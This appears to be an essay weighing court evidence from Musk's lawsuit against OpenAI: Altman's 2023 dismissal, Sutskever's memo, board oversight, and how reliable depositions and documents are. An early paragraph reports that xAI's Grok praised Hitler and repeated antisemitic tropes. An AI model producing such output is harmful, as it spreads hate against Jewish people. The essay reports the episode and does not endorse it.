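Jurors heard little about how xAI behaves in practice. Ars Technica reports that Musk partly lost a fight to keep its safety record out of the trial. Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed limited questions because Musk himself had raised the difference between for-profit and nonprofit motives. Savitt asked whether racist or sexist training material could harm an AI system, and Musk said that reading such things "doesn't mean you'll become racist or sexist". With the jury out of the room, Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyers that "despite these risks" he was building a company "in the exact same space", Fortune (2026) reported.

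The evidence about Grok comes mostly from outside the case. In July 2025 members of a US Senate task force wrote to Musk that Grok had praised Hitler and repeated an antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (U.S. Senate, 2025) blamed xAI for not taking reasonable measures to prevent this. The posts came within days of Musk's announcement that Grok had "improved" significantly. In early 2026 regulators were investigating Grok again, this time over the images it generated.

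OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, though she called this a "speculative opinion". The answer was awkward for Musk because Campbell was his witness and had inside knowledge of OpenAI, but it is not evidence of how xAI tests or releases its models.

Internal evidence about xAI may yet come from another lawsuit. In June 2026, a few weeks after the verdict, a former xAI engineer who now runs an AI safety think tank sued the company, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). This is only an allegation so far, but if the case reaches discovery, xAI may have to hand over internal messages like those Musk's suit forced OpenAI to disclose.

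## Altman's dismissal in 2023, and what he said about oversight and ownership

OpenAI's promises about safety depended on someone being able to overrule its chief executive. At Bloomberg's technology summit in June 2023, Altman said that the board could fire him and that this was important. He also said he had no stake in OpenAI, as he had told the US Senate under oath a month earlier. If the directors could remove him and he gained nothing from OpenAI's growth, the public had less reason to worry about his power.

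Five months later the board fired him, then took him back within days. In July 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to give Musk's lawyers documents about the dismissal and allowed them to look for conflicts of interest, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). The testimony that followed is relevant to both of Altman's statements.

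### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered, "No, I'm paid enough for health insurance, I have no equity in OpenAI" (quoted in PoweredbyAI's *Who trusts Sam Altman?*, 2026), and Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer.

Three years later, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo accused Altman of not telling the Senate about an interest he held through a Y Combinator fund. Altman confirmed the interest. "I didn't mention it in that testimony," he said, but he thought people understood well what it meant to be "a passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether Altman had thought Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor.

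A venture fund buys shares in start-ups with money from investors, called limited partners. The fund owns the shares, and its managers decide how to vote them and when to sell. If the fund sells them at a profit, the limited partners receive part of the proceeds. Altman's answer was therefore accurate about shares in his own name, but it was incomplete because Kennedy had asked about money, and Altman stood to gain if OpenAI became more valuable.

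Altman was more forthcoming at the Bloomberg event, where Fortune (2023) reported that he mentioned an "immaterial" interest through Y Combinator and joked about taking one share "so I never have to answer this question again". In December 2023, the AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote that he had found out about the interest by "poking around" and that "no equity" was "only half the truth" (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Altman had mentioned the interest at the Bloomberg event six months earlier, which weakens the charge that he hid it, but he had left it out of what he said under oath.

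"Immaterial" is harder to check because nobody has published Altman's share of Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI, though the fund's records would show it. Gruber, citing an unnamed source, puts the stake at about 0.6 percent, which would be worth over $5 billion at OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852 billion. If Altman were entitled to one percent of that stake, he would have about $50 million, and in 2023 he would have had far less.

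Altman's best defence is that he had no direct stake in OpenAI, while Brockman's shares are worth about $30 billion and Sutskever's about $7 billion. In September 2024 Altman and OpenAI's chief financial officer said at a meeting that investors were worried about his lack of a stake, according to Fortune (2024), and the board's chairman, Bret Taylor, confirmed that directors had discussed giving Altman one. Those investors evidently did not consider his Y Combinator interest significant. Altman also testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, Bloomberg reported.

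Journalists have both understated and overstated Altman's financial interest in OpenAI. Burleigh (2025), in *OpenAI may soon be the most valuable private company*, repeated that he "holds no equity" without mentioning the fund. After the cross-examination, Tech Brew's *Altman’s day in court* reported that he had told the Senate he had no equity stake when "it now appears" he did. An interest in a fund that owns shares is a financial interest, but not ownership of the shares themselves.

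### The startup fund

The difference between equity and a financial interest mattered because Altman also sat on the nonprofit's board. Fortune reported in 2023 that he had originally declined a stake so that most of the directors would be independent of the company. Toner testified that an independent director meant "one with no financial interest in OpenAI". That is a stricter test than having no equity, and someone with money in the Y Combinator fund would narrowly fail it.

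Toner was referring to a different fund, the OpenAI Startup Fund. On The TED AI Show in May 2024, she complained that Altman had not told the directors he owned it. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes her deposition on how they found out. At a dinner, other guests asked Adam D'Angelo, a director who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's investors. He emailed the board to ask, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman was the owner.

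OpenAI does not dispute that Altman owned the fund. It started in late 2021 and had $175 million in commitments by May 2023, with Microsoft among its outside investors, according to Axios (2024). OpenAI told Axios that it wanted to start quickly and that the easiest way was "to put it in Sam's name". OpenAI has also said that Altman had no personal financial interest in the fund. He gave up ownership in April 2024.

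Toner was right that Altman owned the fund. She testified under oath, and in specific terms, that he had not disclosed this, but D'Angelo's emails would be better proof than her own account. Her testimony that he had a financial stake conflicts with OpenAI's account. The fund's partnership agreement should show who was entitled to its profits, but it is not in the public record.

Altman's other investments create conflicts of interest even if he has "no equity" in OpenAI. GeekWire reported that he owns about a third of the fusion company Helion Energy, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025. He said in his deposition that OpenAI intended to do business with Helion if its technology worked. At trial he said he had consistently stayed out of OpenAI's dealings with Helion.

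### The board's reasons

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been candid with it. People have since suggested that the directors really acted on safety fears, that Sutskever was defending his own position, or that some directors favoured Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff. Altman told the jury he had "doubts" that the board's stated reason "was the full reason", but press accounts don't report him naming another.

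Toner's explanation has stayed much the same. In the interview she said the directors could no longer believe what Altman told them. In video testimony quoted in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), she said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". The resistance to oversight was the part she could describe from her own dealings with him.

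Tasha McCauley's deposition is more useful as a check on Toner, because a lawyer took her through six incidents and asked whether each had contributed to the decision. She said all six had, according to Heath.

| Incident | Did Toner raise it in her interview? | What McCauley could know first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to add an AI safety expert to the board | No | How the search went |
| Altman's statement that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | Probably, as "inaccurate information" about safety processes | What he told the directors |
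| A GPT-4 test in India without a joint safety review | Not by name | Whether he disclosed it to the directors |
| The release of ChatGPT without notice to the board | Yes | Whether anyone told her |
| Altman's claim that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | Yes, in outline | What she had really said |
| Altman's account of the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | Not by name | Only the screenshots she saw |

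The descriptions of the incidents are the lawyer's, and McCauley mostly answered "Yes". On the first incident, the lawyer spoke of Altman's "foot-dragging", but McCauley said only that the failure to add independent members and a safety expert had "exacerbated our concerns". Toner was more direct in her own deposition, saying that Altman had contributed significantly to a deadlock and had generally proposed candidates with a commercial background. The people under consideration included the safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Paul Christiano.

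McCauley's answers support Toner's claim about ChatGPT, since both directors have sworn that nobody told them in advance. Her answers also make Toner's complaint about safety processes easier to investigate, because someone with access to the safety board's records could check whether it had approved the three enhancements when Altman said it had.

The evidence that Altman lied to get rid of Toner is good but incomplete. McCauley knows whether she ever said that Toner should leave, and she agreed that Altman had misrepresented her. But only someone who heard Altman talk to the other director can confirm what he said. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Toner's removal with Altman but did not remember the specifics.

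He did remember, though, that he thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish a paper critical of OpenAI, and that he had supported removing Toner "at least at one point". Toner's interview gave the impression that Altman was the one who wanted her out. But this director, one of the four who voted to dismiss Altman, had also supported removing her, perhaps only weeks before the vote.

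Altman gave the jury little to rebut these accounts. When Molo listed former colleagues who had called him dishonest, Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said, "I'm sure there is some time in my life where I have not," according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. When Molo asked him to acknowledge that the board had accused him of a lack of candour, he replied that "they asked me to come back the next morning". That reply doesn't show whether he had misled the directors, who may well have regretted the dismissal by then. OpenAI's lawyers later complained to the court about "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported.

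### Sutskever's memo

Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, mostly about a 52-page memo he had written for the board's three independent directors, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever confirmed that he had believed this and had thought the right response was "termination". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

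Sutskever wrote the memo at the directors' request. He had been talking to three of them about Altman, and one, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes his trial testimony as being about a year spent collecting evidence. But in the deposition he said he had been *considering* Altman's removal for at least a year, and he objected to the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible. Bloomberg also reported from the trial that he had been thinking about his concerns for a year. Unless the trial transcript supports Reuters' wording, it is safer to say that he had wanted Altman gone for a year and assembled the memo when the directors asked.

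Most of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever said she had supplied "most or all" of the screenshots, including texts between Altman and Brockman. He "fully believed" what she told him, and he did not check several of the memo's most damaging claims:

- He wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap.
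- He wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati had told him this too, and he did not ask Brockman.
- He wrote that Altman had set Murati and Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, against each other. His source was again Murati.
- He named Peter Welinder and Diane Yoon as people who had been present at some of the events, but spoke to neither.

When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not approached the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." The memo did suggest that the directors talk to two other colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had.

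The claim about Y Combinator is doubtful. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the firm, has said publicly that it did not remove Altman and did not want him to leave. Gruber points out that Graham may have billions of dollars at stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, and that he has conspicuously not vouched for Altman's honesty. Those are reasons for caution about Graham as a character witness, but he is still the better source on this point because he was there, while Sutskever heard the story third-hand.

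Sutskever knew other parts of the memo firsthand. He testified that Altman had told him and a researcher named Jakub, evidently Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting demands from Dario Amodei, who wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Telling two people different things can be lying, but a manager may also do it to put off a quarrel. The Pachocki episode also concerned Sutskever's own standing, which somewhat supports the theory that he acted partly to protect that standing.

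The memo is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests, and it overlaps with Toner's evidence. Toner said in the interview that two executives had come to the board with complaints and screenshots. She testified that the process began when Sutskever confided in her. The other executive was probably Murati. If so, many of the complaints that seemed to come from two people came from Murati. Reuters also quoted Sutskever as saying that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

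Still, Sutskever did not retract the memo. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of one episode, Sutskever said no. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) mistakenly calls it a memo "by" Brockman. According to MLex (2025), Sutskever's lawyers resisted handing it over, but Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order to give it to Musk's side, writing that the board had reviewed the memo before firing Altman. The order did not require Sutskever to publish it.

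### The merger proposal

Sutskever also testified in the deposition that OpenAI's board had discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, but that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". He recalled that Toner was the most supportive. The talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles, which he could not describe.

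Eddy had led up to this by asking about Toner's connections to Anthropic. Toner and Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, had both been associated with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Toner had also just published a paper that praised Anthropic. Someone could use these facts to argue that the directors had removed Altman to help a competitor.

The dates make that hard to establish. Sutskever placed the proposal on Saturday 18 or Sunday 19 November, just after the dismissal. The board needed someone to run the company by then, so the talks could have been a response to the crisis. Asked whether Anthropic had contacted any director that month, Sutskever said he had heard speculation but "nothing definitive". A message between Toner and Anthropic from before 17 November would be relevant evidence, but none is public. The merger talks show that most of the board would consider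 giving OpenAI to a competitor, which helps explain why its staff and investors were so alarmed.

### Which pages are public

The typed copy of the deposition that most people have read contains only 27 of at least 353 pages (128–132, 166–169, 300–312 and 349–353). Much of this excerpt concerns the Brockman memo and Sutskever's shares. Musk's lawyers were then asking the court to order more disclosure on both subjects, which probably explains the selection.

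Those pages also have gaps. Near the end, Sutskever answers "I was not aware" to a question that does not appear, and the other lawyers object that the question broke the court's confidentiality order. Page 168 ends with Molo asking why the board reinstated Altman. Page 169 has only a note that no response was recorded, probably added by whoever typed the copy. Heath, using the larger set of papers unsealed in January 2026, quotes an answer from the same deposition that is missing from the typed copy. When asked why he had withdrawn his support for the dismissal, Sutskever said, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed."

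Even that larger release was partial, and Hixson had ordered a second session about Sutskever's shares. The memo was Exhibit 19, and the lawyers had agreed to return their copies, so the transcript includes only the lines they read aloud. If a statement is missing from this text, that doesn't show Sutskever never made it.

### What Sutskever stood to gain or lose

In the deposition, Sutskever refused, on his lawyer's instructions, to say how much his OpenAI shares were worth. Musk's lawyers argued that the stake might bias his testimony, according to The Logic's *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake*. Sutskever called the court's order to disclose it "clearly erroneous" and an invasion of his financial privacy, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*. At trial, he said it was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters'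 *Former OpenAI executive Sutskever discloses nearly $7 billion stake in AI firm* (2026).

He therefore had a lot to lose if Musk won and the court undid OpenAI's restructuring. This makes his criticism of Altman more believable, since it helped Musk, but it is also a reason to be more careful with his testimony that helped OpenAI. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he supported OpenAI's position that Musk had negotiated no special promises when he funded the nonprofit. Musk's lawyers asked to treat Sutskever as a hostile witness because of the shares. The judge refused, but gave both sides extra freedom in questioning him.

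The legal fees are weaker evidence of OpenAI's influence on Sutskever than they may seem. When Molo asked whether OpenAI was paying his lawyers, Sutskever said it was "probably the case", because he did not know who else it would be. He had received no bills and said he had not discussed the lawsuit with anyone at OpenAI. His lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, did not act as if she worked for the company. She repeatedly objected to Eddy's questions and at one point accused Eddy of coming close to harassment.

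Sutskever also had reasons to be unfair to OpenAI. He runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, which investors had valued at $32 billion by the autumn of 2025. He had also helped to dismiss Altman, so he would want people to think he had good grounds. Yet he criticised his own side, telling Eddy that the process was "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". At trial he added that the directors had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good".

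Sutskever may have changed his mind about removing Altman in November 2023 to save OpenAI, as he told the court, or to protect his shares. According to Heath, he had about $4 billion in vested shares at the time, a figure inferred from a text in which Lightcap estimated the cost of buying out employees with and without Sutskever. He would have lost most of that if OpenAI had collapsed. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday after the dismissal he was not concerned about losing his equity. He had also voted to remove Altman with the same fortune at risk, so greed is a poor explanation for the vote, though it could still have influenced his reversal.

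On what Altman said to him directly, Sutskever is a strong witness. On what Altman said to Murati, her own testimony is better.

### Whether the board could fire Altman

The board had the legal power Altman described, and used it to dismiss him. Whether that power mattered is harder to establish, but even evidence from before the dismissal suggests it may not have.

In April 2023, two months before the Bloomberg event, Altman emailed the directors that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and he should probably leave. Quora's product Poe used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner testified that the board had agreed to rule out only directors closely involved with a company training its own competing models, and that D'Angelo's conflict did not meet that standard. Brockman then offered a different reason for him to leave. Toner came to believe that Altman and Brockman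 were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active director. Her reading may be too suspicious, since a customer who also sells competing models is an awkward board member.

She also testified that Altman proposed a campaign contribution of several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd, a former director whom he still expected to return to the board. Altman dropped the idea after she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

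Sutskever said in his deposition that he had waited to act until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors had left for other reasons. Altman told his audience in June that the board could fire him, but by Sutskever's account, for much of the previous year it would not have done so whatever he did.

The directors could not make the dismissal last. Most employees were ready to leave with Altman, and Microsoft was discussing hiring him and most of his staff. PoweredbyAI reported Taylor's testimony that the company rehired Altman because his departure would effectively have ended OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the jury that he and his colleagues had considered 14 possible directors for a board that would serve if Altman returned. They vetoed at least two. Nadella described this input as suggestions and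 called the dismissal "amateur city".

Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that it would be consistent. Her answer follows from the nonprofit's purpose, which was to benefit humanity rather than to preserve a company, though many people found it shocking. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case. A board will rarely use its power to dismiss a chief executive if doing so means losing the organisation.

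Altman conceded to Fridman in March 2024 that the board had the legal authority to fire him but that in practice this had not worked. His 2023 statement was therefore true about the board's legal power but incomplete about how well that power worked, since he had told the public it was a safeguard.

OpenAI's witnesses said the present arrangement works better. Taylor called Altman "forthright", and Zico Kolter, who oversees safety for the board, said nobody had interfered with that work since he joined in 2024. Both men joined after Altman's return. When Molo asked Altman whether he would ever fire himself, Altman said he had no plans to. The trial record contains no later attempt by the board to fire him.

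## How far court records can be trusted over interviews

One way to read this case is to trust the private papers and sworn answers over anything the founders told a podcaster. When Musk wrote his 2017 emails, he did not know that OpenAI would succeed, that he would start a competitor, or that a jury would read them. Witnesses at the trial risked prosecution if they lied, and lawyers holding their old messages could challenge them on the spot. Podcast guests face neither risk, and the host has seldom seen the documents.

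The opposing view is that a lawsuit produces a biased archive. Lawyers request, withhold and file papers in order to win, so the surviving record covers the legal issues well but little else. Even a complete set of emails leaves out much, because people rarely explain what their colleagues already understand. An interview may therefore contain the only explanation anyone gives of why something mattered.

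The Italian oral historian Alessandro Portelli made the best-known argument for taking such explanations seriously. He studied how people in the steel town of Terni remembered Luigi Trastulli, a young worker who died in a clash with police in March 1949 during a protest against Italy joining NATO. Many of the people Portelli interviewed placed the death in 1953, amid street fighting over mass dismissals. Portelli thought this mistake was worth studying. The town had not been able to respond to the killing when it happened, and moving it to 1953 made it part of a fight people were proud of.

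Musk's story that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a speciesist may be useful in a similar way. It is doubtful as an account of cause and effect, but it is good evidence of what Musk now thinks OpenAI was for. Portelli's argument supports only that second use. He could interpret the error only because written records had shown him it was an error. Unlike the steelworkers of Terni, Musk was also suing for $134 billion, which could have given him a reason to favor one version of events. Where an interview and a dated email disagree about what happened, the email should normally be trusted over the interview.

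### What historians learned from the tobacco papers

Historians have had the most practice with the internal papers of tobacco companies, which American lawsuits forced the companies to release from the 1990s. *Technical Recommendations for Preserving Industry* (UCSF Industry Documents Library, 2021) counts more than 15 million documents in the archive that holds these papers, including some from opioid, chemical and food companies. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) puts the January release in Musk's case at thousands of pages.

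Researchers who use the tobacco papers often combine them with interviews. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* is based on a review of 2,340 documents and interviews with 20 officials, industry representatives and health advocates. The researchers did the interviews because Lebanon's state tobacco monopoly and health ministry kept their own files closed, and they used the answers to explain the documents and confirm their contents.

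Documents are also weak evidence of influence. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* found that companies coordinated extensively in presenting information to a scientific committee, but concluded that the written record alone could not show what effect the information had. Similarly, the messages to Musk about the capped-profit arm establish what people told him, but not what he read or believed.

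Historians who used this archive also took sides. According to The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians*, forty had testified for the industry and two were testifying for smokers. One of the two, Robert Proctor, spent sixteen hours under oath after emailing a colleague about graduate students doing research for the industry's defence. An article on History News Network argues that historians working for the industry distorted the record through careful selection and omission, and generally did not falsify anything. Anyone compiling quotations from Musk's case can mislead readers in the same way.

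### What the lawyers chose to file

Lawyers in a lawsuit can select a small fraction of the available documents. In the Minnesota tobacco case, they picked about 7,000 of the several million documents that British American Tobacco kept at Guildford in England. They looked for those most relevant to the trial and the people of Minnesota, so whole types of document may be missing from the set.

When one side quotes a passage selectively, the correction usually comes from the other side, which can publish the rest, as OpenAI did with the 2017 call notes and parts of Brockman's journal. OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's use of the journal "staged for maximum misrepresentation" and said he had picked from hundreds of pages, The Next Web reported. But an opponent corrects only what hurts its own case, and nobody in this case had a reason to file a document that embarrassed both sides or helped neither.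 Judge Gonzalez Rogers's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) also limited the time available, giving Musk and the OpenAI defendants 24 hours each for their whole case on liability, including opening and closing arguments.

Parties to other lawsuits are better placed to correct the record. Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York asked for Brockman's entire journal, and Magistrate Judge Wang granted their request in March 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). In June, OpenAI argued that an order to hand over four deposition transcripts from Musk's case did not cover the accompanying exhibits. Wang gave it until the next afternoon to produce them or pay $100 a day, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rebukes OpenAI for failing to produce the exhibits* (2026).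 The exhibits matter because witnesses spend much of a deposition agreeing or disagreeing with documents that the transcript does not show. However, the public sees none of this material unless someone files it or shows it at a trial.

Until then, readers can at least check who filed any quotation, what that side had to prove, and whether the other side has published a longer version.

### Privilege, sealing and redaction

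Legal privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers about legal advice. It keeps some of the most useful papers out of the court record, because companies consult lawyers about the decisions that later cause trouble. For example, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo could skip a safety review. A memo containing the department's advice would be strong evidence of whether he was right, but OpenAI could probably claim privilege over it.

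Privilege also limits testimony. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asks who has copies of the memo about Brockman. Sutskever's lawyer tells him not to reveal anything he learned from his own lawyers, and Molo learns little more than that Sutskever's lawyers have a copy.

A company can also use privilege selectively by publishing the favourable conclusion of a confidential inquiry and withholding the rest. Musk's lawyers raised this objection to WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal, which Bret Taylor had cited against Toner on The TED AI Show. Without the full report, a reader can't tell how the firm reached its conclusion or what it left out.

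Tobacco researchers can at least see that a privileged document exists, even if its contents are secret. Under a settlement and a later judgment, the companies may keep privileged papers off their public websites but must list them, according to UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Privileged and Confidential Documents*. Researchers can also question the privilege claims. LeGresley and Lee (2017) examined whether British American Tobacco had used privilege improperly to keep Guildford papers from later plaintiffs. In most lawsuits the parties exchange such lists only with each other. A public list in Musk's case would show which documents were withheld as privileged.

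Sealing is easier to challenge because a judge has to approve it. In her second pretrial order, from March 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused most of one group of sealing requests and let Musk black out one sentence.

After OpenAI posted redacted emails in March 2024, some readers used AI to fill in the missing names. A language model can propose a name that fits the sentence and the length of the black bar, but several names may fit, and the model will tend to favour people already famous in connection with the story. Such a guess is useful for deciding where to look next, but it should never appear in a quotation. Finding another copy of the same document is a better way to recover a name. OpenAI's version hid the name of the person Musk called "exactly right" in February 2018, but the exhibit Musk's lawyers filed in November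 2024 showed that it was Andrej Karpathy. No other copy has yet shown who warned Musk in January 2016 about open-sourcing AI.

### Deleted messages and unrecorded talk

In September 2025 OpenAI complained that Musk had handed over a "paltry" number of text messages with Shivon Zilis and Jared Birchall, who managed his family office. According to Swift (2025), in *Musk texts face close US court scrutiny after OpenAI cites 'paltry' production*, the judge took the rare step of ordering all three to search every message between them, instead of the usual search for agreed terms. A brief that OpenAI (2026) filed against Musk's companies in a separate Texas case quotes an order of the same date as finding that "something has likely gone significantly wrong" with Musk's text messages. The quotation needs checking against the order itself.

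In its brief, OpenAI makes the wider accusation that Musk prefers messages that delete themselves. It quotes a Delaware court that thought it likely, in Twitter's 2022 suit against Musk, that people on his side had let relevant Signal messages disappear. It also cites a sworn statement by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said that he and Musk discussed business only on Signal and XChat, and that Musk set the messages to vanish within a week. He now works for OpenAI, which is a reason for caution, but he was describing his own conversations.

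These allegations concern the years since 2021, so they do little to undermine the record of 2015 to 2018, when the founders argued at length by email. But they suggest that any future account of xAI will have less evidence to draw on.

Musk's opponents also avoided leaving records. Altman preferred not to discuss fundraising by email in December 2018, and Sutskever sent his memos to the board in a form meant to disappear. The memo about Brockman survived anyway. According to MLex, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson noted that the public had known only that it was "self-deleting", so Musk's lawyers had no reason to think they could get it until Sutskever's deposition. A disappearing message may still exist in a screenshot, on the recipient's phone or in a lawyer's file.

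Researchers studying the tobacco companies had to deal with documents being deliberately destroyed. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* therefore treats its findings as a conservative account of what the companies did. That is sensible for estimating the size of a known activity, but it works less well for judging motives, because the missing messages could just as easily have made someone look better. If a party destroyed messages on purpose, American courts can sometimes tell jurors to assume that the messages were damaging to that party. Someone checking an interview has no finding of deliberate destruction to rely on here, and should leave open whether the lost messages were damaging.

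### What an oath does to testimony

American lawyers may rehearse witnesses before they testify, as long as they don't tell them to lie. A rehearsed witness learns to answer only the question asked and to repeat a safe phrase. Brockman's testimony that his journal entries expressed frustration may be true, but he gave it after months of preparation. His 2019 interview with Fridman has the advantage that there was no lawsuit to prepare for, although he was promoting a company at the time.

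Companies can cause the opposite problem by sending a witness who knows too little. In the New York copyright case, Wang found that an OpenAI employee testifying on the company's behalf was not properly prepared, and that repeated objections and the answers he gave as a result had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning.

Courts try to stop witnesses from matching their stories. Gonzalez Rogers ordered witnesses to stay out of the courtroom until they had finished testifying, but such orders don't normally cover the parties. The news site Local News Matters reported that Altman sat and listened to Brockman's testimony before giving his own. Agreement between Altman and Brockman is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and a witness who was kept outside, and much weaker than agreement with something one of them wrote in 2017.

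Sworn testimony is still limited by what the witness remembers. Sutskever testified that he did not remember when D'Angelo had asked him for the memo about Altman, or what exactly he had said. He was also unsure whether he had shown the final version to Murati. "I don't remember" is a safe answer for a witness because it is hard to disprove, but it is also what an honest person would often say two years later. The checker should record it as no evidence either way, not as a denial.

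People also tend to remember themselves at the centre of events. Musk testified that he recruited Sutskever. Brockman told the jury that he had done it himself, pressing Sutskever through several changes of mind until a last-minute text message brought a yes. Both men may well be describing real conversations. Altman's launch-day email to Musk, which said that Sutskever "just gave his word", supports Brockman's timing but does not establish who persuaded Sutskever.

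In one case, an unsworn statement contradicts sworn testimony. Sutskever's deposition described the directors' support for merging OpenAI with Anthropic. After it came out, Toner wrote on social media, "This part is false." She said she had not arranged the board's call with Anthropic and that she disagreed with his recollection of the others' views, according to Marketing AI Institute. Toner knows better than Sutskever whether she arranged the call, and he testified that he did not know who approached whom. Her post is better evidence than his deposition on that question, although she has a reputation to protect and nobody has cross-examined her on it. But the two accounts conflict on what the directors thought of the merger, and notes of the call would be the best way to resolve that.

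Second-hand testimony can also mislead, because the witness swears only to what they heard. Sutskever testified truthfully that Murati had told him certain things, but he never checked them. To avoid this, a reader can trace each claim back to the first person who saw the event and count everyone who repeated it as the same source.

### What the jury did not see

On 25 April 2026, two days before jury selection, Musk texted Brockman to gauge his interest in a settlement. Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. Musk allegedly answered that by the end of the week Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America", and added, "If you insist, so it will be."

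OpenAI's lawyers disclosed the exchange in a filing late on Sunday 3 May, Bloomberg reported, and asked to present it to the jury through Brockman, who was due to testify the next day. According to KEYT, they argued that it "tends to prove motive and bias" because it showed that Musk was suing to attack a competitor, but Gonzalez Rogers refused the request.

Press accounts give two different reasons for the judge's ruling. The Next Web says she ruled that settlement communications are inadmissible. Local News Matters and KEYT both say she told OpenAI's lawyers that they should have raised the message while Musk was on the witness stand. The second version is more likely to be right. The Next Web describes Brockman's testimony as still to come, so it was probably written before Monday's ruling and may be describing the general ban on settlement evidence in the first pretrial order. American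 rules of evidence bar settlement talk as proof that a claim is valid or invalid, but a judge may admit it for another purpose, such as showing bias. OpenAI's lawyers could have asked Musk about the message, since he testified for three days after sending it.

The Next Web also reports that Brockman asked Musk to drop only the claims against individuals, which would have been a different offer. Readers can check the wording in OpenAI's filing, though that is also one party's account.

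Someone checking an interview is free to use the text. It is a threat and suggests that Musk wanted to damage the two men's reputations. But he might have written the same thing if he sincerely believed they had stolen a charity, and people bluster when they negotiate. The text also doesn't show what anyone promised in 2015 or 2017.

In her second pretrial order, Gonzalez Rogers kept three other items from the jury for reasons that had little to do with whether they were true.

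| Evidence | Why she excluded it | What a reader can still use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to OpenAI's restructuring | Nobody from either office would be there to answer questions | Showing that they did not object, which is less than showing that Musk was wrong |
| WilmerHale's findings on Altman's dismissal | They would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself" | Showing what OpenAI announced in public |
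| A former OpenAI executive's posts of May 2024 about why he left | Hearsay, and irrelevant to the time limit on Musk's claims | Showing the reasons he gave at the time |

### Private thoughts and public poses

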